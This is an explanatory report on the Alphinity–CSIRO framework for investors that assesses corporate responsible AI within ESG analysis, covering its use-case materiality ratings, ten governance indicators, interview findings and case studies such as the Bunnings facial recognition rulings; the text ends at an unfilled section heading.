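# The Alphinity–CSIRO framework for investors on responsible AI and ESG

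## What is the framework, who made it and who has used it?

The Alphinity–CSIRO framework is a method for investors to examine how responsibly a company uses artificial intelligence. Alphinity, a fund manager in Sydney, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published it in April 2024 in the report *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG*, together with a toolkit of spreadsheet templates. In the full method, an investor identifies which of a company's uses of AI matter, scores how the company governs its AI, and then questions the company in detail if the first two results warrant it. *Integrating ESG and AI*, published in August 2024 by project team members Lee, Perera and colleagues, sets out the scoring formulas and the history of the project.

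The framework is a method of ESG analysis. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the non-financial factors many investors use to assess companies. These include carbon emissions, water use, staff diversity and working conditions, board composition and audit quality. Investors consider these factors for various reasons. Alphinity's are largely financial, because problems in any of these areas can disrupt a business or raise its costs.

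Much of ESG work consists of deciding which issues are material, meaning important enough to affect the analysis of a particular company. Alphinity's *2025 Responsible Investment Report* (2026) describes how the firm's analysts rate more than 40 topics for each company from 1 (high opportunity) to 5 (high threat), considering how soon the effect might come and how large it might be. The material issues differ widely between companies. They include the rehabilitation of mined land and the protection of heritage sites for the miner BHP, and data privacy and responsible AI for Meta. The framework applies the same idea to individual uses of AI, which it sorts into high, medium and low materiality.

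Alphinity and CSIRO adopt a definition of responsible AI as the practice of developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while limiting the risk of harm. This definition is too broad to score a company against, so the partners tied it to Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which the Australian government endorsed in 2019. The principles cover such things as fairness, privacy and accountability.

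### The gap the authors saw

ESG frameworks already covered some issues related to AI, especially data privacy and cyber security, but Alphinity and CSIRO found no measures in them for responsible AI. An analyst could use a standard list to ask a bank about its last data breach, but the list had no question about whether the bank tests its lending model for bias. Companies also disclosed little on their own. In 2023, the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social and environmental performance, looked at 200 companies and found that 19 had public AI principles.

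Alphinity also saw a need for a framework because the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which it uses to pick shares for two of its strategies, do not cover AI. According to Money Management's *AI presents greater threat than climate change*, the firm concluded that investors would have to build their own frameworks. The one Alphinity later built does not include the Goals. Jessica Cairns, who ran the firm's ESG work, encouraged companies to use AI and did not regard it as an ESG risk in itself. She worried about poor data, gender bias, unsafe products and human rights breaches where companies used it badly.

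Lee and colleagues argue for assessing responsible AI within ESG, rather than in a separate review, because investors may have more power than anyone to push companies towards responsible AI, and many investors already use ESG to judge companies. Responsible AI and ESG also cover many of the same issues. For example, an analyst who already asks about working conditions can also ask about AI that monitors workers.

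### The partners and the project

Alphinity is a small firm for the money it manages. At the end of 2025 it had 21 full-time employees and A$30 billion under management, in five strategies that each hold between 20 and 55 stocks. It picks those stocks itself and talks to companies often, with 220 meetings on ESG matters in 2025 by its own count. This probably helps to explain why so much of the framework depends on conversation.

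Data61, CSIRO's digital arm, did CSIRO's share of the work. It had developed Australia's AI ethics framework in 2019, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO, fund manager partner on responsible AI framework*, and its researchers had since compiled a bank of questions for assessing AI risk and a catalogue of metrics. So the principles, the questions and many of the metrics came from Data61, while the investors chose the ESG topics.

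The two organisations first talked in early 2022, about sustainable technology in general, and started the project in February 2023. Lee and colleagues describe a team of nine: three AI researchers, three investors or ESG specialists, a designer, a project manager and a senior adviser from industry. The team spent its first months reading earlier work, choosing companies to approach and writing a questionnaire. The investors drafted the ESG questions, and the researchers drafted the questions on AI.

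From April to September 2023, Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed 28 listed companies in eight sectors. One investor and one researcher asked the questions while colleagues took notes. They did not record the interviews because the companies were sharing sensitive information. The investors and researchers then analysed the notes separately and compared their conclusions in workshops. The team studied another 25 companies using only public documents.

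The design work ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The researchers wrote a first version, and a smaller core group met every week for nearly five months to revise it. The investors tried each version in their own work and asked for changes. For instance, the second step includes some governance indicators because the investors already used them and wanted them included.

Lee and colleagues present the five months of weekly revision as continuous evaluation by real-world clients, and count it as an advantage over tools whose makers tested them only at the end. But the clients were Alphinity staff on the project team, and two of them are co-authors of the paper. The process is good evidence that the templates suit the way Alphinity works, and only weak evidence that they would suit, for example, a pension fund with two thousand holdings and no time for interviews.

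### The three steps

The first step is organized by use case, meaning one application of AI in one industry, such as credit scoring in finance. The second step covers the company as a whole, and the third covers its practices under each principle.

| Step | Purpose | What the investor works from | Result | Contact with the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case analysis | Find companies that use AI in ways that matter | A prepared list of 27 use cases in nine sectors, with ratings for regulatory risk, environmental and social impacts, and how widely the effects could spread | High, medium or low materiality for each use case | None required; public documents can be enough |
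| 2. Governance indicators | Judge how well the company oversees its AI | Ten yes-or-no indicators | A score out of ten | A short talk with investor relations, because public documents settle only some of the ten |
| 3. Deep dive | Examine the company's practices against the eight ethics principles | 42 questions, with guide metrics that a company could measure and disclose | A score from 0 to 5 on each question and a rating for each principle | Meetings with the company's AI experts, after a thorough desk review |

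Investors can follow the steps in order or use just one. An investor with a large portfolio might use only the first step to screen whole sectors. For a meeting next week, an investor might take only the deep dive's eight leading questions, one for each principle. Alphinity and CSIRO recommend the full deep dive for companies that are investing heavily in AI and have material use cases, which makes sense given the work involved.

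Their worked example runs through all three. An investor is looking at an imaginary Australian consumer company that uses AI in its supply chain and plans to use it in marketing and customer service. From the annual report and other public statements, the investor identifies four use cases and finds two of them material, both at the medium level. The investor then confirms the uses in a call to investor relations and, based on the call, gives the company a governance score of five out of ten. Because of that score and a worry that AI in customer service might harm the company's reputation, the investor goes on to the deep dive, but for only four of the eight principles. The investor ends up with four requests for management, the first of which is to publish a responsible AI policy. These requests form an agenda for engagement, the industry's term for direct talks in which an investor often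 asks for changes. The exercise does not produce a decision to buy or sell.

Twelve ESG topics run underneath the steps and link them to the analyst's existing work:

- Environmental: greenhouse gas emissions, resource efficiency, and impact on ecosystems.
- Social: diversity, equity and inclusion; human rights; labour management; customers and community; data privacy and cybersecurity; health and safety.
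- Governance: board and management, policy, and disclosure and reporting.

AI can help or harm on any of the environmental and social topics. Training an AI model takes a lot of energy, for example, but a model that tunes industrial equipment may save fuel. The first step uses only these nine topics, because governance varies with the company rather than the application. In the deep dive, all twelve topics serve as filters. An analyst who cares about carbon emissions can select that topic in the spreadsheet and get the four questions about it.

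### How it compares with earlier tools

Lee and colleagues compare the framework with four predecessors. Henrik Sætra's AI ESG protocol (2023) guides company directors and managers through four parts: a description of the firm's AI, its main impacts, the risks and opportunities, and a plan of action. Matti Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed senior Finnish experts about using ESG analysis to audit AI. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, proposed a framework with three environmental, three social and three governance metrics. The World Economic Forum's 2024 playbook is the most similar because it is also for investors. It covers AI risks and how to raise them with companies.

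In the comparison, all four cover the ESG topics fully and the eight ethics principles partly. Each omits contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge what an AI system does to them. The Forum's playbook also omits accountability, and Sætra's protocol also omits fairness and transparency. The new framework covers all the topics and principles and is the only one of the five with a toolkit.

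Lee and colleagues chose the criteria and did this rating themselves. They had built their framework on the eight Australian principles and the twelve topics, so it was almost certain to cover them. Their text also does not fully match their table. They write that most earlier work concentrates on environmental topics, but give all four works full marks for ESG coverage. Their claim to offer a toolkit is stronger, because they provide a spreadsheet with the sectors, questions and scoring scales already filled in. An analyst with forty companies to assess would find that more practical than a discussion of why investors should ask.

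### Who has used it

In a launch media release that CSIRO also carried, Alphinity said it hoped the toolkit would become an industry-wide standard. Lee and colleagues report coverage by 23 media outlets within a day of the launch and more than 1,000 downloads of the report within a week. About 100 people downloaded the toolkit, which required them to leave their contact details. Several investment companies, which the paper does not name, asked for or accepted follow-up meetings. This response shows interest in the framework, but not whether anyone has used the toolkit's spreadsheet to score a company.

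Six months later, Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI in business, reused the material in *AI and ESG* (2024), an introductory guide for ESG staff inside companies rather than for investors. The guide reproduces the descriptions of the twelve topics, the diagram that links them to the ethics principles, and the sample questions and metrics from the deep dive. It is weaker evidence of outside demand than it seems, because the Centre had been part of CSIRO and Judy Slatyer, who led the Centre's think tank on responsible AI, was on the project team.

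The fullest record of the framework's use is Alphinity's own *One Year On*, published in May 2025. It describes 15 further company meetings in which the framework guided the discussion. Alphinity most often asked companies to publish a responsible AI policy, and made this request to CaixaBank, Intuitive Surgical, Schneider Electric and Aristocrat Leisure. Alphinity also used the framework to assess Aristocrat, which makes gambling machines and games, and judged that the company was building a good foundation, but did not give the score.

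The clearest case of use by anyone else is Medibank, an Australian health insurer that suffered a major data breach in 2022. Medibank compared its own practices with the framework and has set up a working group that reviews each use of AI before it goes live. Alphinity records this as a milestone that answers its main feedback. However, Medibank may well have made the change anyway after the breach, and the account comes from Alphinity, which had asked for it. By the end of 2025, Medibank was still considering whether to publish a policy. MercadoLibre, the Latin American online retailer, also told Alphinity that the framework had helped guide its internal practice. Both are companies under assessment rather than fund managers, the users for whom the partners designed the framework.

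Alphinity now uses the framework routinely. The results inform its general ESG ratings, the issues it raises with companies, and its votes on shareholder resolutions about AI. In 2025, for example, it supported a resolution at Amazon that sought stronger board oversight of human rights risks. That year, excluding governance topics, responsible AI ranked among the five most material issues for Alphinity's global holdings, but not for its Australian ones.

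Alphinity also changed the framework in 2025. The original mainly covers companies that develop or deploy AI, but the firm had come to think that much of the environmental and social risk lay further up the supply chain. It added a component on chip manufacturing, data centres and cloud services, covering issues such as water use, strain on electricity grids and conflict minerals. It also added an indicator to the governance step, on whether a company applies its AI commitments to purchasing and its supply chain, and another to the deep dive, on the environmental impact of AI across that chain.

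These are in-house revisions. In January 2026 CSIRO's website still offered the report and a spreadsheet, with no mention of a revised edition, under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to adapt and share the templates. Lee and colleagues planned to survey people who downloaded the framework and the toolkit, which was one reason for collecting contact details. Their paper describes the survey as future work, so it has no responses from investors outside the project about their attempts to use the framework.

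## How does it judge whether a company's use of AI is material?

The first step rates uses of AI rather than companies. An investor finds out what a company does with AI and looks up each use in the toolkit's list. Each use's materiality rating combines its regulatory risk, the number of environmental and social topics it affects, and how far its effects could spread.

### The 27 use cases

The list has three use cases for each of nine sectors. The sectors are adapted from those of the Australian share market. The project team picked the use cases from investors' reports on AI and media coverage, and two investors gave input on the ratings. The table combines the use cases with the sector totals in the team's August 2024 paper.

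| Sector | Use cases | Regulatory risk | Environmental and social impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Product development; automation; risk management (predicting system failures) | 1 medium, 2 not determined | 2 high, 1 medium |
| Health care | Research and testing; clinical care; product development | 2 high, 1 medium | 3 medium |
| Financials | Insurance pricing; fraud detection; credit scoring | 1 high, 2 medium | 3 medium |
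| Consumer discretionary | Supply chain management; personalised offers; in-store surveillance | 1 high, 2 medium | 3 medium |
| Industrials | Process automation; asset maintenance; logistics | 3 medium | 3 medium |
| Energy | Energy efficiency in buildings; infrastructure maintenance; balancing supply and demand | 2 high, 1 medium | 3 medium |
| Real estate | Property valuation; facility management; customer service | 3 medium | 3 medium |
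| Materials | Material discovery; finding mineral deposits; health and safety | 1 high, 2 medium | 2 high, 1 medium |
| Telecommunications | Network management; customer service; fraud detection | 3 medium | 3 medium |

### Regulatory risk

Alphinity and CSIRO adapted four risk categories from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and added a fifth for uses that they could not place:

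- Unacceptable: AI with significant potential to manipulate people or exploit vulnerable groups such as children, and social scoring by public authorities. The Act bans these uses.
- High: AI that may create a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are biometrics, critical infrastructure, credit scoring and tools that scan résumés. Companies must run risk and quality management systems, keep careful records and write technical documentation.
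- Medium: AI that falls outside the unacceptable and high categories and interacts with people. Companies must tell users enough for them to decide whether to go on using it.
- Low: AI with less potential for harm, such as spam filters and AI in video games. The report gives no specific guidance for it.
- Not determined: uses that nobody has definitively classified, for example because there is too little information.

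Of the 27 use cases, 18 are rated medium for regulatory risk, seven are rated high, and two have no determined rating. None is rated low or unacceptable. The two rated high in energy are software that predicts failures in power plants and grids, and software that balances supply with demand. Both are rated high because they concern critical infrastructure.

The definition of the medium category suits a customer service chatbot, since customers may want to know that they are talking to a machine, but it suits asset maintenance poorly. Software that predicts when a conveyor belt will fail has no customer to inform, and seems closer to a spam filter than to a chatbot. Yet all three industrial uses have a medium rating, as does facility management, which includes running a building's heating. The fact that a technician reads the prediction and acts on it doesn't set the software apart, because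 people also read what a spam filter lets through. It looks as though medium became the default for anything that was not high, so an investor who sees "medium" can't assume that the company has any duty to notify users.

The two undetermined uses, product development and automation, are both in information technology. The team needed more information to rate them, which is reasonable because the legal risk of an AI product depends on what the product does. But this leaves software companies, some of the heaviest users of AI, without a regulatory rating for two of their three listed uses.

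European law is also an odd standard for judging many Australian companies. Alphinity and CSIRO chose it because they regard Europe as the global standard-setter. It works well for a company like CaixaBank, a Spanish bank that is investing €5 billion in AI. After speaking to its head of data governance, Alphinity was satisfied that the bank was prepared for AI regulation. An Australian lender with no business in Europe faces different laws. The National AI Centre pointed out in 2024 that privacy, anti-discrimination and workplace safety law already applied to AI in Australia, while the country's AI safety standard was voluntary. For such a lender, the rating is more useful as a rough guide to how much harm its AI might do than as a forecast of legal costs.

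The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties, including those for credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The report's guidance on the categories doesn't include dates, so investors have to get them from the current law.

### Environmental and social impact

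For each use case, the investor marks nine topics, three environmental and six social, with a plus for an opportunity, a minus for a threat, or both. "N/A" means the effect is limited.

Alphinity and CSIRO see both a threat and an opportunity in most of the ESG topics. AI's energy use can add to greenhouse gas emissions, but engineers can use a digital twin, a virtual model of a plant or machine, to find ways of burning less fuel. On diversity, equity and inclusion, a model can repeat the biases in its data or introduce new ones, while hearing and visual aids that use AI can help people with disabilities. Governments and companies can use AI for surveillance that breaches human rights, but also to look for signs of modern slavery in supply chain data.

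Under labour management, the threat is job losses, especially among lower-paid workers with little financial security, and the opportunity is for AI to take over repetitive tasks and fill labour shortages. AI sensors can spot unsafe practices before someone gets hurt, but automated machinery can fail and cause injuries. Large datasets create privacy and security risks, though AI also helps to detect fraud and cyber attacks. Under the customer and community topic, AI can improve products and service, but unreliable AI can damage a company's reputation.

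The report describes only opportunities for the other two topics, resource efficiency and ecosystem impact. AI can save water, land and energy, and help monitor deforestation and pollution. Neither description mentions the water that data centres use or the hardware they discard. The National AI Centre copied these descriptions into its guide, but warned elsewhere in the guide about water use, electronic waste and embedded carbon, meaning the emissions from making the equipment. In 2025 Alphinity also raised the possibility of data centres having to restrict their water use in a drought.

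The impact rating is a count of the topics with a plus, a minus or both. If N is that number:

- High impact: N is 8 or 9.
- Medium impact: N is 4 to 7.
- Low impact: N is 3 or less.

The count doesn't depend on how large an effect is or whether it is good or bad. A use that brought small benefits on eight topics would rate high, while a system that wrongly denied people medical treatment might rate low because it affected only human rights, inclusion, and health and safety.

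The team defends the rating on the grounds that investors care about opportunities as well as threats. This is fair if an analyst uses the rating as a prompt to read the whole row, which still shows the pluses and minuses, but less convincing if they sort a portfolio by the rating alone, because the best and worst uses of AI could end up together at the top.

Counting topics also favours uses that have both environmental and social effects. There are only three environmental topics, so a use with only environmental effects can never rate above low, however much damage it does. A use with only social effects can affect at most six topics, which rates medium. To rate high, a use must affect at least two environmental topics. An AI lending model could discriminate against millions of people and still not rate high because it had no effect on ecosystems or resource use.

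The count barely distinguishes between the use cases. It puts 23 of the 27 at medium, none at low and four at high, all in information technology and materials. One mark can take a use case from seven topics to eight, and so from medium to high, yet whether, say, a mining tool has more than a "limited" effect on inclusion is a matter of judgement. Input from two investors is not much to base such judgements on.

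### Where data centres fit

Greenhouse gas emissions get a single mark for each use case. If AI helps a delivery company shorten its routes, the investor can enter a plus for the fuel saved and a minus for the electricity the model uses, but the entry does not show which effect is larger.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency findings reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). The agency expected this to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). These figures include data centres that do work other than AI. Even so, a method that looks at one application at a time will tend to miss a total this large, because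 each chatbot or forecasting tool adds only a little, and much of the power use belongs to the cloud companies that host it rather than to the bank or retailer that an investor is assessing.

Alphinity's later work supports this view. In 2025 Alphinity wrote that environmental risks were particularly significant in the short term for large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. Data centres fit better in the supply chain component that Alphinity added to its own version of the framework that year than in the original list of use cases. The original toolkit covers energy use in the deep dive, but an investor who stops after the first step will not reach it.

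### Impact scope and the final rating

Investors often distinguish between risks to one company, to an industry and to the whole economy. The framework uses only the last two for impact scope. An AI use case has industry scope if its risks could build up across an industry when companies manage them badly, and systemic scope if it poses a material risk to the economic system. Eight use cases in six sectors have systemic scope, including credit scoring and clinical care.

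The toolkit then adds up the three factors:

F = w₁R + w₂I + w₃S

Here R is the score for regulatory risk, I the score for environmental and social impact, and S the score for impact scope. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all 1. Materiality is high if F is 2 or more, medium if F is at least 1 but below 2, and low if F is below 1. Users can change the thresholds or replace the result with their own judgement.

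Neither the report nor the August 2024 paper gives the numbers that R, I and S can take. An investor who wants to check the arithmetic would have to look for them in CSIRO's spreadsheet, *Responsible AI ESG Framework for Investors*.

The obvious guesses at the scores don't match the report's ratings. If each score started at 1, every use case would total at least 3 and rate high. If scores started at 0, with 0 for industry scope, 1 for medium and 2 for high, the supply chain tool in the report's consumer-company example would still total 3 and rate high, since it has medium regulatory risk, high impact and industry scope. The report rates it medium, so either the real scores are smaller or someone adjusted the rating. The example also includes a fourth factor, future uptake, which is not in the formula.

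Credit scoring shows how the factors combine. Its regulatory risk is high because access to credit is one of the essential services in the high-risk category. Like the other two financial use cases, it has medium impact, meaning it affects four to seven of the nine topics. Its scope is systemic. F is therefore the sum of the scores for high risk, medium impact and systemic scope.

Even without those numbers, a reader can infer that credit scoring should rate high on materiality, unless someone changed the ratings by hand. The team reports that five sectors have at least one high-materiality use case and that energy has two, so at least six use cases rate high. Credit scoring has the wider scope and the highest regulatory rating that any use case received, so only the four use cases with high impact could score above it.

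The rating seems right for credit scoring, but it does not show whether a particular lender's model is good or bad. MercadoLibre, for instance, uses data from its own shopping platform to lend to people whom banks serve poorly. The same model could bring people into the financial system or unfairly shut them out. The issues Alphinity lists to consider there are bias and inclusion, regulatory risk, and social licence (public acceptance of a business).

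Of the sectors, energy ranks highest for materiality and telecommunications lowest. The published totals do not fully explain why telecommunications is last, because telecommunications, industrials and real estate all have three medium ratings for regulatory risk and three for impact. Another factor, most likely impact scope, must account for the difference.

The ranking also depends on a narrow idea of materiality. ESG analysts usually rate issues company by company, but the framework gives the same credit-scoring rating to a bank that uses AI for every loan and a bank that is testing it on a few hundred applications. The team acknowledges that the regulatory ratings are for general screening and leave out the company's circumstances. The manual override is meant to deal with such differences, and an investor should probably use it often, because otherwise the first step mostly shows which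 sector a company is in.

### What the list misses

Because the list is organized by sector, it leaves out uses common to all sectors, such as hiring. Alphinity and CSIRO name résumé scanners as high-risk AI, but recruitment is not among the 27 use cases. An investor who relied on the list could examine how a retailer uses AI to plan deliveries and miss that it also uses AI to screen thousands of job applicants.

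The list also omits everyday office uses. When Alphinity assessed Aristocrat Leisure, the company's newer uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, included programming, creative work, marketing and general productivity. Only marketing has a near match in the list, which is personalised offers in the consumer sector.

General-purpose agents are even harder to classify. These AI systems carry out many steps towards a goal, often across several programs. One agent might answer customers, write code and order supplies, which would be three different use cases in the toolkit. Alphinity noted in 2025 that agents would make decisions about AI more complex.

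Users can update the 2024 list by adding their own entries, but adding an AI agent exposes weaknesses in the ratings. The agent's regulatory category would depend on its task, so "not determined" might be the only accurate answer. Because an agent can do so many things, it could affect nearly every topic and would then rate high for impact, even if the company used it only to tidy spreadsheets. Entering each important task separately would be better, though it would take more work.

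Alphinity has since moved away from the sector list. It still begins with use cases, but its 2025 table lists eight broad ones, several of which span industries. Logistics, for example, covers Estée Lauder's demand forecasts, Walmart's predictions of food spoilage and the automated distribution centres of Coles, an Australian supermarket chain. The table gives the two to four issues that matter most for each use. Some are governance issues, which the original first step leaves out. The issues for logistics are resource efficiency, safety and productivity, and job losses. The table has no count of topics and no high, medium or low rating. Alphinity's analysts then look at what each company is doing to reduce the risks.

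## How does it score AI governance, and what did companies report?

The first step covers what a company does with AI, and the second scores how the company oversees it. The second step uses ten yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. A total of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 is moderate and 8 to 10 is strong. Alphinity and CSIRO based the indicators on standard governance frameworks, companies' public disclosures and their own interviews.

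### The ten indicators

| Group | Indicator | What earns the point | Where an investor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 1. Board accountability | A director or board committee has explicit responsibility for responsible AI, and the board gets a structured report on it at least once a year | Committee charters for the first part, the company for the second |
| | 2. Board capability | At least one director has strong technology experience | Directors' biographies |
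| Commitment | 3. Public policy | The company publishes a responsible AI policy that follows a recognised standard and covers ethics and company values | Company website |
| | 4. Sensitive use cases | The policy covers high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, and requires extra oversight and approval for them | The policy if it is public, otherwise the company |
| | 5. Target | Clear targets support the policy or commitment, such as a share of staff to train or a cut in AI incidents | Annual reports or the company |
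| Implementation | 6. Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI, possibly alongside other duties | Usually the company |
| | 7. Employee awareness | A specific programme teaches staff about AI and the ethical and ESG issues it raises | Usually the company |
| | 8. System integration | The policy is part of existing processes, including risk management, product development, procurement and ESG | The company |
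| | 9. AI incidents | The company tracks incidents and reports them internally to management | The company |
| Metrics | 10. Metrics | The company publishes measures linked to its policy | Annual or sustainability reports |

The last column is partly inference, because Alphinity and CSIRO don't specify which indicators an investor can check using public documents. The public policy and the metrics are easy to check because they count only if the company publishes them. Incident tracking is much harder to see from outside, so an investor mostly has to rely on what the company says about it.

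A company can earn points for an internal policy even if it has no public one. For example, the imaginary consumer company in the report gets the point for sensitive uses because its internal policy bans facial recognition for surveillance in stores.

Several indicators have more than one condition, and the guidance has no rule for a company that meets only some of them. If a bank makes a board committee responsible for AI but reports to it only when something comes up, analysts could disagree about whether the bank earns the point. The report also describes the public policy in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the policy has to cover testing and transparency as well as ethics and values, but the appendix leaves out testing and transparency. A short statement of ethical principles might therefore meet only the appendix's description.

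Equal weighting has some odd results. A company with no responsible AI policy could still rate moderate by getting five points for board accountability, board capability, dedicated responsibility, staff awareness and incident tracking. Another company could rate strong without tracking incidents or having anyone on its board who understands technology. A director's career in software counts as much as a working system for catching AI failures, though the system is probably a better guide for investors to what will happen when a model goes wrong.

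Alphinity and CSIRO expected few companies to meet all the framework's requirements at first, and wanted investors to use the gaps to press for better disclosure. The list works well for that purpose because investors can raise specific gaps in a meeting, such as having no public AI policy and no metrics, whatever the company's total score.

### What the interviews found

The 28 interviewed companies were large and listed, and about 60% were Australian. The sector percentages imply seven financial companies, six in information technology, three each in communications, industrials, energy and consumer discretionary, two in materials and one in real estate. None was in health care, one of the nine sectors in the first step.

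A further 34% of the companies that the team invited declined. Some said they were not far enough along with AI, and others worried about market sensitivity. The companies that agreed were therefore probably ahead of the average, which makes the results look worse for listed companies in general:

- 40% had an internal responsible AI policy.
- 10% shared their policy publicly.
- 62% had an AI strategy or were starting one.
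- 42% met the team's test of board capability.

The 10% figure is ambiguous. About three companies had public policies if it means 10% of all those interviewed, but only one did if it means 10% of those with internal policies. The 62% doesn't match a whole number of the 28 companies, since 17 would be 61% and 18 would be 64%. The team may have left some companies out of that calculation.

The 42% figure comes from a looser test than the indicator the team later wrote. A company passed if it had one director with strong capability in technology or AI, two with some capability, or evidence that it was working on awareness and training. Under the indicator's guidance, only a director with strong experience counts, so fewer than 42% of companies might have earned the point.

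Many companies told their boards about AI opportunities and uptake only case by case, whereas climate change and workplace safety could be standing agenda items. Many had also not thought about managing AI risk through procurement, even though a company that buys its AI depends on the supplier's testing. The original list covers procurement only as part of system integration, which may be why Alphinity later gave the supply chain its own indicator.

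Companies most often linked AI to concerns about privacy and cyber security. None raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern. Some companies had tried wearable devices and cameras to keep workers safe, and found that employees worried about surveillance and the use of their biometric data. That is arguably a human rights issue, but the companies seem to have treated it as a privacy one.

The team's desk research on another 25 companies showed a similar gap between activity and disclosure. All 25 had announced a recent AI initiative, but only 52% presented AI as a key opportunity in recent annual reports.

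These figures and the World Benchmarking Alliance's count of companies with public AI principles describe 2023, so neither is a current average. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports how individual companies and industries responded to investors who asked them about ethical AI. After three years of such requests, the Alliance argues that naming the companies is now necessary to encourage further engagement.

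### What the case studies show

The report includes 11 case studies of companies that took part. Several describe practices that match particular indicators.

Microsoft has the clearest process for sensitive uses. Any AI system that meets its definition of a sensitive use must go to its Office of Responsible AI for review. The company also has a Responsible AI Council and 150 "AI Champions" worldwide, and it publishes examples of uses that need extra checks. An analyst could award the points for sensitive uses and dedicated responsibility on this evidence.

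ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, has ethics principles that its board endorsed. The bank uses them to evaluate proposed uses of AI, and aims to build high-risk AI for customers in-house. It had added directors with technology experience some years earlier. This is good evidence of board capability but weaker evidence of board accountability, because endorsing principles once doesn't show that the board gets a report every year. Transurban, which runs toll roads, comes closer to meeting the accountability indicator because it has dedicated board reporting on AI.

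In 2021, Commonwealth Bank formed an exclusive partnership with H2O.ai, a Silicon Valley company with a cloud platform for machine learning, and bought a minority stake in it. The report praises the two for building AI together while sharing the risks and responsibilities. It doesn't explain who is responsible if a jointly built model treats a customer unfairly, which is what an investor would most need to know.

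MercadoLibre keeps people involved in its AI processes to reduce risk, and told the team that this could slow the development and launch of new tools. The admission makes its account more believable, since a company that names a safeguard's drawback has probably experienced it. The company also describes its use of AI in a public transparency report.

Shell has hundreds of uses for AI, including software that spots warning signs before a pump fails, and more than 11,000 people belong to its internal AI community. The report concludes that Shell has a head start in thinking about responsible AI because it began using advanced statistical methods in the late 1970s and 1980s. This doesn't follow, because long experience with forecasting may make a company good at AI without making it careful about bias or privacy. Shell's preparations for the EU AI Act are better evidence of a head start.

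The account of Accenture, a consulting firm, has a similar problem. Alphinity and CSIRO single it out as one of the few companies with public AI targets. They list this under responsible AI targets, but the target they describe is to double Accenture's AI workforce from 40,000 to 80,000. The indicator's examples are training staff and reducing incidents, so a hiring goal should not earn the point.

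The other four cases are shorter on evidence of results:

- Westpac, another large bank, keeps a register of its AI applications and has a working group to oversee AI decisions.
- Woodside, an energy company, set up its responsible AI framework in 2018 or 2019 and holds monthly workshops for staff.
- Mirvac, a property group, weighs the risks and rewards of each use case.
- Keysight, a technology company, has an executive on an advisory committee of NIST, the US standards agency.

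All 11 company profiles are favourable. The companies had volunteered for interviews and consented to the use of their quotes and case studies, and the report introduces them as examples of companies "leading the way". It doesn't score them on the ten indicators. Scores would have shown whether the companies that impressed the interviewers also did well on the indicators, and how well the indicators distinguish good companies from average ones.

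### Does good ESG performance signal good AI management?

AI is changing too fast for most companies to have much of a record on it, so Alphinity and CSIRO suggest looking at how a company has handled older issues such as cyber security and diversity. They argue that a board that has been careful with those will probably be careful with AI. CSIRO's Liming Zhu made the same point at the launch, calling a strong ESG record "an indicator of confidence for investors", according to CSIRO.

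Habits from other ESG work could plausibly carry over to AI governance, since the same directors and risk managers often deal with both. But the report bases this on its interviewers' impressions, with Keysight and Mirvac as examples, and does not compare companies' ESG ratings with their governance scores. The interviews also give a reason to doubt that these habits carry over easily, because boards that discuss safety at every meeting were not hearing about AI regularly.

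According to the report, the Australian conglomerate Wesfarmers does cross-disciplinary governance well, because leaders from different parts of the company meet to decide on AI risks and projects. But after the report came out, Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that two chains Wesfarmers owns, the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount chain Kmart, had broken privacy law by using facial recognition in their stores.

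Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021, according to *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator. The Commissioner ruled against the chain in November 2024. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the Commissioner's findings. Customers had not consented, and unclear or missing signs left them unaware that Bunnings was collecting their biometric data. Staff lacked training on the technology, and the company had no clear policy on how to manage the information. The Commissioner also found that the system was disproportionate to the problem of theft and violence in stores.

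Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which ruled on 4 February 2026. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, describe the appeal as partly successful. The tribunal overturned the finding on consent. The OAIC explained after the ruling that Bunnings could rely on exemptions for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting staff and customers. But the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not been open enough about the system or given proper notice, and said the company should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. The finding that Bunnings lacked appropriate policies and procedures also stands, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. The Commissioner did not appeal.

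Kmart used facial recognition in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022 to detect refund fraud. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that the Commissioner found Kmart had indiscriminately collected the biometric data of everyone who entered, and ordered it to apologise. The regulator did not seek a fine, according to CHOICE's *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*. The August 2025 decision is still under review, and the tribunal has scheduled hearings for early 2027.

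Both chains had stopped using the systems before the 2023 interviews, and Wesfarmers may have improved its governance by then. The rulings came after the interviews, so the team could not have known the outcome. Even so, the case suggests that investors should be cautious about inferring good practice in stores from a good committee at head office. A conglomerate gets one score, so a "yes" based on the parent company could conceal a subsidiary that doesn't meet the standard.

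The Bunnings case gives more support to the indicators themselves. The tribunal's ruling leaves largely a failure of governance rather than a ban on the technology, so an analyst who had asked Bunnings directly about sensitive uses, staff training and risk management would have asked about the right things. Altiorem, an Australian library of sustainable finance research, records that Alphinity discussed AI governance with Wesfarmers after the framework was finished.

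### Will AI augment jobs or replace them?

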